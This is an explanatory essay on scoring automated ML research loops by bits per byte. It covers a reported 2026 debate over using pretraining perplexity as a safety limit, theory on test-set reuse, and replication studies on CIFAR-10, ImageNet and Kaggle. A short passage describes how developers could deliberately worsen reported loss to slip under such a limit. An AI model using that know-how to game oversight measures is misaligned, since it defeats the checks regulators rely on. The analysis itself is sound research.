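Bits per byte also measures how far the model's forecasts could compress the text. An ideal compressor using those forecasts would need about L / log 2 bits to store the text. At one bit per byte, it would shrink the text to an eighth of its size, because a byte is eight bits.

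### The logged sessions

Karpathy published logs of two sessions that started from the same score:

| Session | Experiments | First score | Best score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89 | 0.9979 | 0.9773 | 0.0206 |
| Second | 126 | 0.9979 | 0.9697 | 0.0282 |

The agent began the second session by applying the main improvements from the first, so the session was not an independent repeat. One of these improvements was halving the batch size, which lets the model make more updates in five minutes. The agent spent most of the remaining time on new ideas. Some of the most useful involved the network's initial weights and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update.

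The gain of 0.0282 bits per byte adds up to about 28 bits over 1,000 bytes, so the final model typically gives a passage of that length about 300 million times the probability that the baseline gave it. The compressed size falls by just under 3%.

Some earlier gains disappeared in the second session. A gradual start to training over the first 5% of the run "did NOT reproduce", and the random seed 137 did not help either. Karpathy commented, "These things are fragile." The seed only sets the random numbers used in training, so a search that selects one seed over another has found a lucky run, and there is no reason to expect that seed to help once the rest of the script changes.

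### Does the search use up the validation set?

One reader of the second log asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The reader thought that, with enough agents and experiments, the settings would very likely be adapted to that set in ways that fail on other text.

The objection is right in principle, since every decision to keep an edit depends on the same shard, but the size of the effect depends on how much text the shard contains. If it contained 10,000 documents, for example, and the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 bits per byte across documents, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.0002. By the formula used for AutoStan, the best of 126 worthless edits would then appear to gain about 0.0005. Even twenty lucky edits combined would add only about 0.003, roughly a ninth of the gain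 in the second session.

More validation text does not reduce the noise from training, however. Two runs of the same script can end with different models because they start from different random weights, and small timing differences can change how much training fits into five minutes. Because of this noise, an edit with no real effect can still score differently from the unedited script.

Even so, the loop will keep some worthless edits. Imagine a session in which no edit has any effect and the scores vary only through training noise. The first edit has a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of edits kept out of 126 is

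1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/127 ≈ 4.4

For 700 edits, the expected number of lucky improvements is about 6. A real improvement raises that number, because the new best score usually comes from a single run and is easier to beat by chance than the best score from many runs.

Lucky edits inflate the final score less than their number suggests, because each run has new training noise and luck from that noise does not accumulate. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte, the best-scoring of 126 equally good scripts would look about 0.0026 better than it was. Training noise of that size could explain many small gains, but not the whole improvement of 0.0282.

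Before accepting a small gain, the loop could train the old and new scripts five times each with different seeds and compare the averages. This would take 50 minutes, so doing it for every edit would slow the search considerably. It makes most sense for the few edits that look like improvements.

### Moving the changes to a larger model

In a longer experiment, Karpathy let an agent work on a 12-layer language model for about two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. When Karpathy applied those improvements to a 24-layer model, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by about 11%.

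This is the closest thing to an independent test of autoresearch. The larger model was trained from scratch, so it could not benefit from lucky random numbers in the small runs. The target was also GPT-2's performance, not another record on the score that had guided the search. Under those conditions, changes that had helped only by chance would be unlikely to cut the time needed to reach the target by 11%. Several of the changes also make sense on their own. The agent found poorly chosen settings in the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), an untuned schedule for weight decay, and a part of the network that lacked regularisation, which discourages extreme weights. Karpathy had thought the code was already fairly well tuned by hand.

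The result still doesn't show how much any single change helped, because the 11% is the combined effect of all of them. A few changes could account for most of it while others do nothing. Doubling the number of layers also doesn't show that the changes would help a commercial model, which is vastly larger and trains for far longer.

The time limit causes a related problem. A script that learns quickly at first can lose to a slower one in a longer run, but a five-minute test will always favor the script that learns faster early on. It will also reject changes that help only large models or long runs, and in the log these look like ordinary failures. More validation text would not help, because the score would still measure only performance after five minutes of training, though more precisely.

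### What a lower loss says about ability

Another reader of the log asked whether going from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte noticeably changed the text a model writes or the tasks it can do. The answer doesn't follow from strict propriety. A lower expected log loss means that the forecasts are closer, in KL divergence, to the distribution of the text, but whether the model can then fix a program or prove a theorem has to be tested.

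The same question became a public dispute between two leading AI companies in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). His case rests on the view that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge collection of text, and that the many later techniques mostly make use of it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* quotes the resulting proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (Davidmanheim, 2026).

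Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

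Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later with his company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit, partly because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward.

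Kaplan measured ability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
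| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are not comparable because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's tokeniser produces more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without improving the forecasts. Bits per byte would remove that difference, but the companies would also have to score the same text. A smaller flaw in the index is that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

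Within each company, large drops in loss go with large gains in ability, but small differences in loss are a poor guide. GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum.

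Loss and capability have not improved in a fixed ratio over time either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. When the loss began to fall faster in 2026, the capability index did not speed up as much, according to METR's analysis as reported by 机器之心.

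Some of the irregularity may come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the recent fall might reflect a greater emphasis on code in training, since OpenAI scored its models on code. Mowshowitz doubts that explanation, but mentions that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small and that a change of tokeniser with GPT-4o may have affected the curve.

### Loss and ability in open models

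Models with downloadable weights allow a more direct check, because outsiders can score them all on the same text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the log-perplexity of each one's base model, the version before later training, and adjusted for the tokeniser. All the test text was newer than the models' training data, so they could not have memorised it.

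Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicted the capability index from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace would have continued without any improvement in loss. The results were similar whether he used web pages, code or other text, which weakens Ord's objection, at least for open models.

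The 90% is the share explained by loss and release date together, and release date stands in for everything else that improved over those 18 months. The sample is also small, at nineteen models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Still, the estimate fits Kaplan's examples, since loss is informative about ability but a great deal of progress happens without a drop in loss.

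### Gaming the loss in the other direction

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game a limit on loss. According to 机器之心, he lists several ways to make a model's pretraining loss look worse without harming the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of each update) declines at the end of training, or adding a second training objective. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse loss does the developer almost no harm. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

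Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known data set would be simple.

Strict propriety helps only when the forecaster wants a low (better) score, since anyone who wants a high one can get it by forecasting badly. This objection doesn't apply to Autoresearch, because its agent gains nothing from a worse score.

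Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning applies to automated search only once the search goes beyond pretraining. Autoresearch compares models that have trained for the same five minutes with no later stage, so a clearly lower loss is good evidence of a better base model. If the agent could also edit the reinforcement learning, the loop would discard even helpful edits, because they would not change the pretraining loss. It would also choose GPT-4.5 over o3 if it compared finished models by that loss.

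## The reusable holdout experiment: how repeated use can invalidate a test set

AutoStan and autoresearch both choose each new edit using earlier scores on the same held-out data. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar situation. A theory "accommodates" an observation that the scientist used to build it, and "predicts" one that the scientist did not use. Some philosophers think that only predicted observations can support a theory, while others think that both kinds support it equally well.

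Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use overfitting to explain the difference between prediction and accommodation. Someone who accommodates known data, by adjusting a theory until it fits, may be fitting accidental features of the data, and a good fit is then no surprise. But they suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the scientist's way of fitting the data doesn't guard against overfitting.

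Only the first model in a search purely predicts the held-out data. Every later model is partly fitted to those data, because the search used scores on them to choose it. Since 2014, computer scientists have worked out how much harm this can do and which safeguards limit it.

### Models fixed in advance

Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Let R be a model's true expected loss and R̂ its average loss on n independent held-out points. If someone chose the model without using those points, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading average:

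P( |R̂ − R| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

For k models, the union bound applies, which is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. The chance that any of the k averages is wrong by more than t is therefore at most 2k exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

The worst error across k models scored on n held-out points grows like √(log k / n), so it rises slowly as models are added. With 10,000 held-out points and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. If an engineer chooses a million models before scoring any of them, the best score is still very likely to be within 3 points of that model's true score.

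### Why the argument fails when scores guide the search

The tenth model in a search depends on the nine earlier scores. With different held-out points, those scores would have been different, and the search might have tried a different tenth model. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to a model chosen this way. The union bound has to cover every model the search might have tried, not only the k it did try.

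The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses a tree to count the models that an adaptive search could produce. Suppose the search follows a fixed rule, so its first model is the same whatever the held-out data are. That model can make anywhere from 0 to n mistakes, so its score has n + 1 possible values, and each could lead to a different second model. Each later model branches in the same way, so after k rounds the tree contains at most (n + 1)^k models. The tree does not depend on the held-out data, so the union bound applies with (n + 1)^k in place of k. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, which is k log(n + 1), so the error can grow like √(k log(n + 1) / n).

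With 10,000 held-out points and δ = 5% again, the guaranteed margins in percentage points are:

| Models scored | All fixed in advance | Each chosen from earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 21.5 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 48.0 |

A margin of 48 points is worthless for a yes-or-no question, where guessing is right half the time.

These margins are upper limits, but the true error can grow almost as fast. For example, if 500 models guess yes-or-no labels at random, about half of them will score slightly above 50% on a held-out set of 10,000 points by luck. A majority vote of those models combines their small advantages and scores about 55% on the same set, but it is right only half the time on new data. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that the error from this procedure grows in proportion to √(k/n). Only the final vote depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive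 step is enough to cause this error, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) also point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

The worst case is milder when there are many classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that the number of scores needed to produce a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The paper's best attack on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, used 5,000 scores to raise measured accuracy by about three percentage points. Ordinary research has usually caused far less overfitting than the worst case allows.

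One safe alternative is to use a fresh test set for every model, but this requires far more labelled data. By the formulas in *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019), scoring 100 models to within two percentage points takes about 10,400 labelled examples if the models are fixed in advance, and about a million if each model gets a new test set.

### A classifier that finds a pattern in noise

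In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who overfits to a holdout set by reusing it, without intending to cheat. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points. Each point had 10,000 variables, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss. The variables were unrelated to the label, so every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%.

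The analyst followed a common procedure:

1. Measure each variable's correlation with the label, on the training data and again on the held-out data.
2. Keep the variables whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation of the chance variation.
3. From these, choose the k variables with the largest training correlations.
4. Let each chosen variable vote for +1 or −1, according to the sign of its correlation, with larger values counting for more.
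5. Score the resulting classifier on the held-out data.

With k = 500, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both the training data and the held-out data, but its accuracy on fresh data was 50%. This happened even though step 2 looks like good practice, since it discards any correlation that does not show up in both halves of the data. Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times, and the results varied by less than half a percentage point.

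A short calculation reproduces the 63%. A useless variable passes step 2 about 5% of the time, so roughly 500 of the 10,000 get through. Their average held-out correlation is about 0.015, because step 2 rejected the variables with low correlations. Adding up 500 variables multiplies this average by 500 but the noise only by √500, or about 22. The mean of the total is therefore 0.34 standard deviations towards the right label, and a normal variable with that mean has the right sign 63% of the time.

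For a single classifier fixed in advance, the standard error on 10,000 points is half a percentage point, so the reported accuracy was wrong by about 26 standard errors. The training and held-out accuracies agreed closely because the analyst had used both sets to choose the variables, so their agreement should not reassure an engineer as it normally would. If the analyst had used only the training data in steps 1 to 3, the held-out score would have been about 50%. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation would not help if the analyst used the same data to select variables and to judge the final classifier.

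The second experiment shifted 20 of the variables by 0.06 each in the direction of the label, which made them slightly informative. The best possible classifier would be right about 61% of the time on this data. An analyst who reused the held-out set on pure noise would therefore report higher accuracy than the best possible classifier could truly achieve on data with a real pattern.

### Thresholdout: answers through a noisy comparison

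Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to let an analyst keep asking questions about the same held-out set. The analyst can study the training data freely but never sees the held-out data, and asks for averages such as a classifier's accuracy. A program then answers as follows:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added some random noise.
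3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The simulation used a threshold of 0.04. The training and held-out correlations of a useless variable rarely differ by that much, so Thresholdout nearly always returned the training correlation, and the analyst learned almost nothing about the held-out data while choosing variables. The finished classifier's accuracy was about 70% on the training data, by the same arithmetic as before, but about 50% on the held-out data. This gap exceeded the threshold, so Thresholdout reported the held-out accuracy, and the analyst could see that the classifier was useless. In the second experiment,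 the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

The noise provides differential privacy, which computer scientists first developed to protect personal data. Under differential privacy, changing any one data point barely changes the probability of any answer. A search that uses only such answers can't fit individual points closely, however it uses them. The protection weakens gradually as answers accumulate, so Thresholdout needs a budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that exceed the threshold grows more slowly than n².

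Adding noise to every answer also helps. According to Feldman and colleagues, it reduces the worst error over k questions on n data points from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n, so 10,000 questions multiply the error by 10 instead of 100. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) report in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* that efficient methods can answer about n² adaptive questions, and no more, when the data points are independent. If the data points may be correlated, known methods can answer only about n, and they prove that adding noise cannot do better. Successive days of weather or passages from one book are correlated, so a held-out set of such data may become unreliable after fewer questions.

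The right protection also depends on the number of adaptive steps. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) recommends adding noise to every answer for long chains of dependent questions, and using Thresholdout or separate portions of data for short ones. Dwork's simulated analyst took only one adaptive step, after 10,000 checks that did not depend on each other. AutoStan and autoresearch take a new adaptive step with nearly every edit, so their chains are long.

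Thresholdout would also be awkward in those loops because a flexible model often scores much better on its training data than on held-out data, even when it forecasts well. The difference would exceed the threshold every time and soon exhaust the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the comparison value doesn't have to come from the training data, so a second held-out set could supply it.

### Counting what the search has learned

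A different kind of guarantee comes from limiting how much the search learns from the held-out set. If everything it learns can be written in b bits, it can end with at most 2^b different models. The union bound over those models gives an error of at most

√( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the description-length bound, which Dwork and colleagues proved in a more general form. Suppose a loop tries 100 edits and its search receives only whether each one improved the score. That feedback amounts to 100 bits, and with 10,000 held-out points the margin is 6.0 percentage points, compared with 21.5 when the search receives every exact score. If at most ten of the edits improve the score, there are far fewer possible sequences of feedback, and the margin falls to 4.1 points.

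More feedback can therefore lead to more overfitting. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) reports this pattern in searches for better software around a video-understanding model. The searches used three levels of feedback, each including everything in the level below. When one candidate led another by a point on the validation data, its lead on data outside the search was on average half a point or less, and it was smaller with richer feedback. The gaps between validation scores and scores outside the search imply that the winning candidates carried at least 2.7 bits of information about the validation sample at the lowest level of feedback and at least 5.9 at the highest.

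### The Ladder: only clear improvements count

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests such as those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public ranking. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.01, and follows these rules:

1. Compute the new model's average loss on the held-out set.
2. If it beats the best reported loss by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
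3. Otherwise, repeat the old best loss and reveal nothing else.

For example, if the best reported loss is 0.24, a model with a loss of 0.236 gets the answer 0.24. A model with a loss of 0.228 gets 0.23, which becomes the new best.

The description-length bound explains why this works. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and falls by roughly η at each improvement, so there can be only about 1/η improvements. Recording when each happened and what score it received takes about (1/η) log(k/η) bits. A smaller step makes the reported scores finer but lets more information through. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the total error is

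η + √( log k / (ηn) )

and the two parts balance when η is about (log k / n)^(1/3). The number of submissions again matters only through its logarithm, even though each may depend on all the earlier answers. The price is a slower gain from extra data: leaving out logarithms and constants, 10,000 points give an error of about 0.046, compared with 0.01 for models fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness to the method and improves the 0.046 to about 0.025.

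The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is all that a keep-or-revert loop needs. It also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of held-out data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several agents that search on the same held-out set and share their results would cause the same problem.

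Choosing η before a contest begins is hard in practice, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that reports an improvement if it exceeds one standard error of the point-by-point difference between the two models. This is the paired comparison suggested above for AutoStan, with a lower threshold and the failed scores hidden. They call the test a heuristic because the usual theory of standard errors also assumes that the models don't depend on the held-out data.

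They tried this version on the random-voting procedure, with 4,000 held-out labels. Kaggle's usual method, which reported scores to five decimal places, gave the useless final model a score far better than chance. The Ladder's score was no better than the expected score of the luckiest random guess. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting to prevent, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder preserves a ranking that was already sound.

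In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) use an even stricter version with coding agents, telling them only whether a model beat the best so far.

### What changes for the log score

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to losses with a fixed range. If the loss lies between 0 and M instead of 0 and 1, every margin above is M times as wide. The log score has no such M, because a forecast that gives probability zero to something that happens has an infinite loss, and a single such point makes the average infinite. Tedesco and Finazzi's guarantee for choosing among finished models requires conditions on the tails of the scores for the same reason.

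When outcomes are classes, there is a simple remedy. Let C be the number of classes and p the model's forecast. Mix the forecast with a small uniform share ε:

p′ = (1 − ε) p + ε/C

The new probabilities still add up to one. Each is at least ε/C, so the loss can never exceed log(C/ε). Each is also at least (1 − ε) times the old probability, so the mixing adds at most −log(1 − ε) to the loss on any point, which is about ε. For ten classes, 10,000 held-out points and 1,000 models fixed in advance, the figures in nats are:

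| Uniform share ε | Highest possible loss | Most that mixing can cost | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 9.2 | 0.001 | 0.21 |

A small ε does little harm, because dividing it by ten adds only 2.3 to the cap. Even the narrowest of these margins, however, is far too wide to confirm an improvement of 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that jump between zero and the cap, but most real losses vary much less. Paired standard errors are therefore more useful for small gains, although they give no guarantee once the search has adapted to the data.

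The mixed forecast also has to be the one that people use. If the scoring script mixes in the uniform share but the deployed model doesn't, the score is no longer proper for the model's own forecasts. Suppose there are two classes, ε is 0.01 and an event has a true chance of 0.1%. The script adds about half a percentage point to any very small forecast, so the model gets the best expected score by forecasting zero. The score would then reward a search for making the model certain that the event won't happen, even though it occasionally does. If the model itself does the mixing, its forecasts can't go below 0.5%, which is too high for this event but avoids a disastrous error.

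For measurements such as AutoStan's, mixing in a small share of a broad distribution prevents very high losses within a chosen range, but a narrow enough peak on the outcome can still lower the loss without limit. Rounding the outcomes into a fixed number of intervals turns densities into probabilities, so the formula for classes applies, but the forecast loses any detail finer than the intervals.

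Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, a method that doesn't require a bounded loss. The analyst asks yes-or-no questions about the held-out set, such as whether a model's average log loss is above 1.3, phrased so that "yes" indicates a problem. The program stops answering after a set number of "yes" answers, B. With m questions in all, there are at most about m^B possible sequences of answers, so adaptive questioning multiplies the chance of a false alarm by at most that number. The analyst still needs to know how likely a false alarm is for a model fixed in advance, which for the log score depends on how often extreme losses occur.

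Log-loss values reported at full precision can also reveal hidden labels, so a scoring script should round them or report only clear improvements.

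## CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle: what years of reuse did to real test sets

The worst-case bounds show how badly reuse could damage a test set. To measure the damage from ordinary research, several teams have compared models' old scores with their scores on new data. The best-known comparisons concern CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Most researchers who use ImageNet report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. By 2018, researchers had been tuning models on both sets for almost a decade.

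### Rebuilding the test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new CIFAR-10 test set by repeating the steps used to make the original. The original images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images sorted by keyword. The team traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and drew new images in nearly the same proportions. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a set with more airliners would have been a different test. One author did the job of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates. Another did the job of the researchers who had checked the students' work, rejecting unclear images. The team then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images and ran no classifier on them until the set was complete.

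Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet with 10,000 new photographs. They collected candidates from about the same period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original project had used. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each candidate showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who said it did, and the team chose new images whose frequencies roughly matched those of the old ones.

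### How far accuracy fell

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress. The table shows four models for each data set, from weakest to strongest.

| Data | Model | Old test set | New test set | Predicted for harder images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
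| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |

A fall like this can come from chance, from adaptive overfitting to the old images, or from a difference between the old and new images. Chance accounts for only about one point in either direction. Recht and colleagues compared models from different years to separate the other two causes. If overfitting were the cause, later models should have overfitted more, because they result from more rounds of tuning on the same test images. Gains on the old images would then only partly carry over to the new ones, and a plot of new accuracy against old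 accuracy would flatten at the top.

In the plots, the models instead lay close to a straight line, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so a one-point gain in accuracy on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. The models ranked in almost the same order on both test sets.

A slope above 1 might suggest that later models cope better with unfamiliar images, but a harder test set is enough to produce it. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. If difficulty varies equally within both sets, a classifier with accuracy a on the old images will have accuracy

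Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) − d )

on the new ones. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d measures how much harder the new images are. The last column of the table uses one value of d for each data set, 0.45 for CIFAR-10 and 0.34 for ImageNet, which were picked to fit these models. All eight predictions are within one point of the measured accuracy. The same d takes almost 13 points from a model at 86% but only 3 from a model at 98%, which explains the steep slope on CIFAR-10. If the newest models had overfitted more than the old ones, they would fall clearly short of their predictions. PNASNet falls short by 0.7 points, which is within the sampling error.

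Comparing models in this way can't reveal overfitting that affected all of them equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. In another check in their CIFAR-10 study, they mixed four-fifths of the training images with the old test images, retrained three models on the mixture, and scored them on the remaining fifth. Those images came from the same collection as the old test set, but published comparisons had not used them for scoring. If the models had been overfitted to the old test set, they should have scored lower on these images. Instead, they scored slightly higher. One scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.0% on the old test set, and the best scored between 97.2% and 97.4%, compared with 97.1%. This suggests little or no overfitting to the old test set, at least for these three models.

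### Why the new images were harder

The cause of the fall on CIFAR-10 is still unclear. About 800 of the old test images were near-duplicates of training images, but these explain at most one point of the fall. Retuning one model's settings for the new images recovered 0.6 points. Adding half of the new images to its training data raised accuracy on the other half by less than 0.5 points. Recht and colleagues suspect the cause is small differences in which images the human annotators accepted.

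On ImageNet, the choice of test images clearly affects accuracy. Recht and colleagues made three new test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points lower on the set with 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on the set with 0.93.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the fall to how the team had matched selection frequencies. With about ten workers per image, each frequency is a noisy estimate. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter and the Flickr candidates had not, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an original picture. They compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each. A few will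 land heads every time, and those ten flips can't distinguish them from two-headed coins.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers and found an average selection frequency of 85% for the old images and 81% for the new ones. In the earlier measurements, the new images had been slightly ahead, by 73% to 71%. After they corrected for this matching error, which is a form of selection bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. If the correction is right, adaptive overfitting on ImageNet can account for no more than that remainder.

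### The Kaggle contests

Kaggle contests avoid the problem of rebuilding a test set. Kaggle randomly divides the test data into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the contest, and a private part, whose scores decide the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so a submission that scores much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In nearly all of these, public and private accuracy were almost the same, even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. In some contests there was a gap among the top 10% of submissions, but it was usually about one percentage point or less.

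In five contests scored by accuracy, public scores were on average well above private ones. The gap was largest in a contest to detect surfaces from a robot's sensor data, and its organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not comparable random samples. Another contest had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from brain recordings of only seven people. The other three each had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but they call for broader study before treating this as a rule.

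As a stricter check, they also calculated how often a random division of the test data would produce a gap as large as each submission's. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict in most of the contests they examined closely. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the order adaptive overfitting would produce. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, and many contestants use similar models, so the excess is hard to interpret. With more than 100,000 test examples, the calculation can also detect gaps too small to matter.

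### Contests scored by log loss

Only 29 of the 120 contests used log loss, 15 for yes-or-no outcomes and 14 for several classes. Roelofs and colleagues found much the same pattern in these. Public and private scores agreed well in many contests, and the average differences between them were roughly symmetrical around zero, apart from a few outliers. Explanations for the outliers, found in contest descriptions and discussion forums, included non-random splits and a second stage with different test data.

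This evidence is weaker than the evidence for accuracy, because Roelofs and colleagues had to judge the log-loss plots by eye. The uncertainty of an accuracy score can be calculated from the score and the number of examples, but that of an average log loss also depends on how much the individual losses vary, and Kaggle's published data contain only the averages. A single bad forecast can change the average by more than some of the gains AutoStan accepted. If a model gives something that happens a probability of 0.1% instead of 50%, its loss on that example rises from 0.7 to 6.9 nats, which raises the average over 2,000 examples by 0.003.

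The contests therefore suggest that large overfitting is rare under log loss, but they don't rule out small amounts. They also provide no evidence about probability densities for continuous outcomes, because Roelofs and colleagues left regression contests for later work.

### Tuning on the test set deliberately

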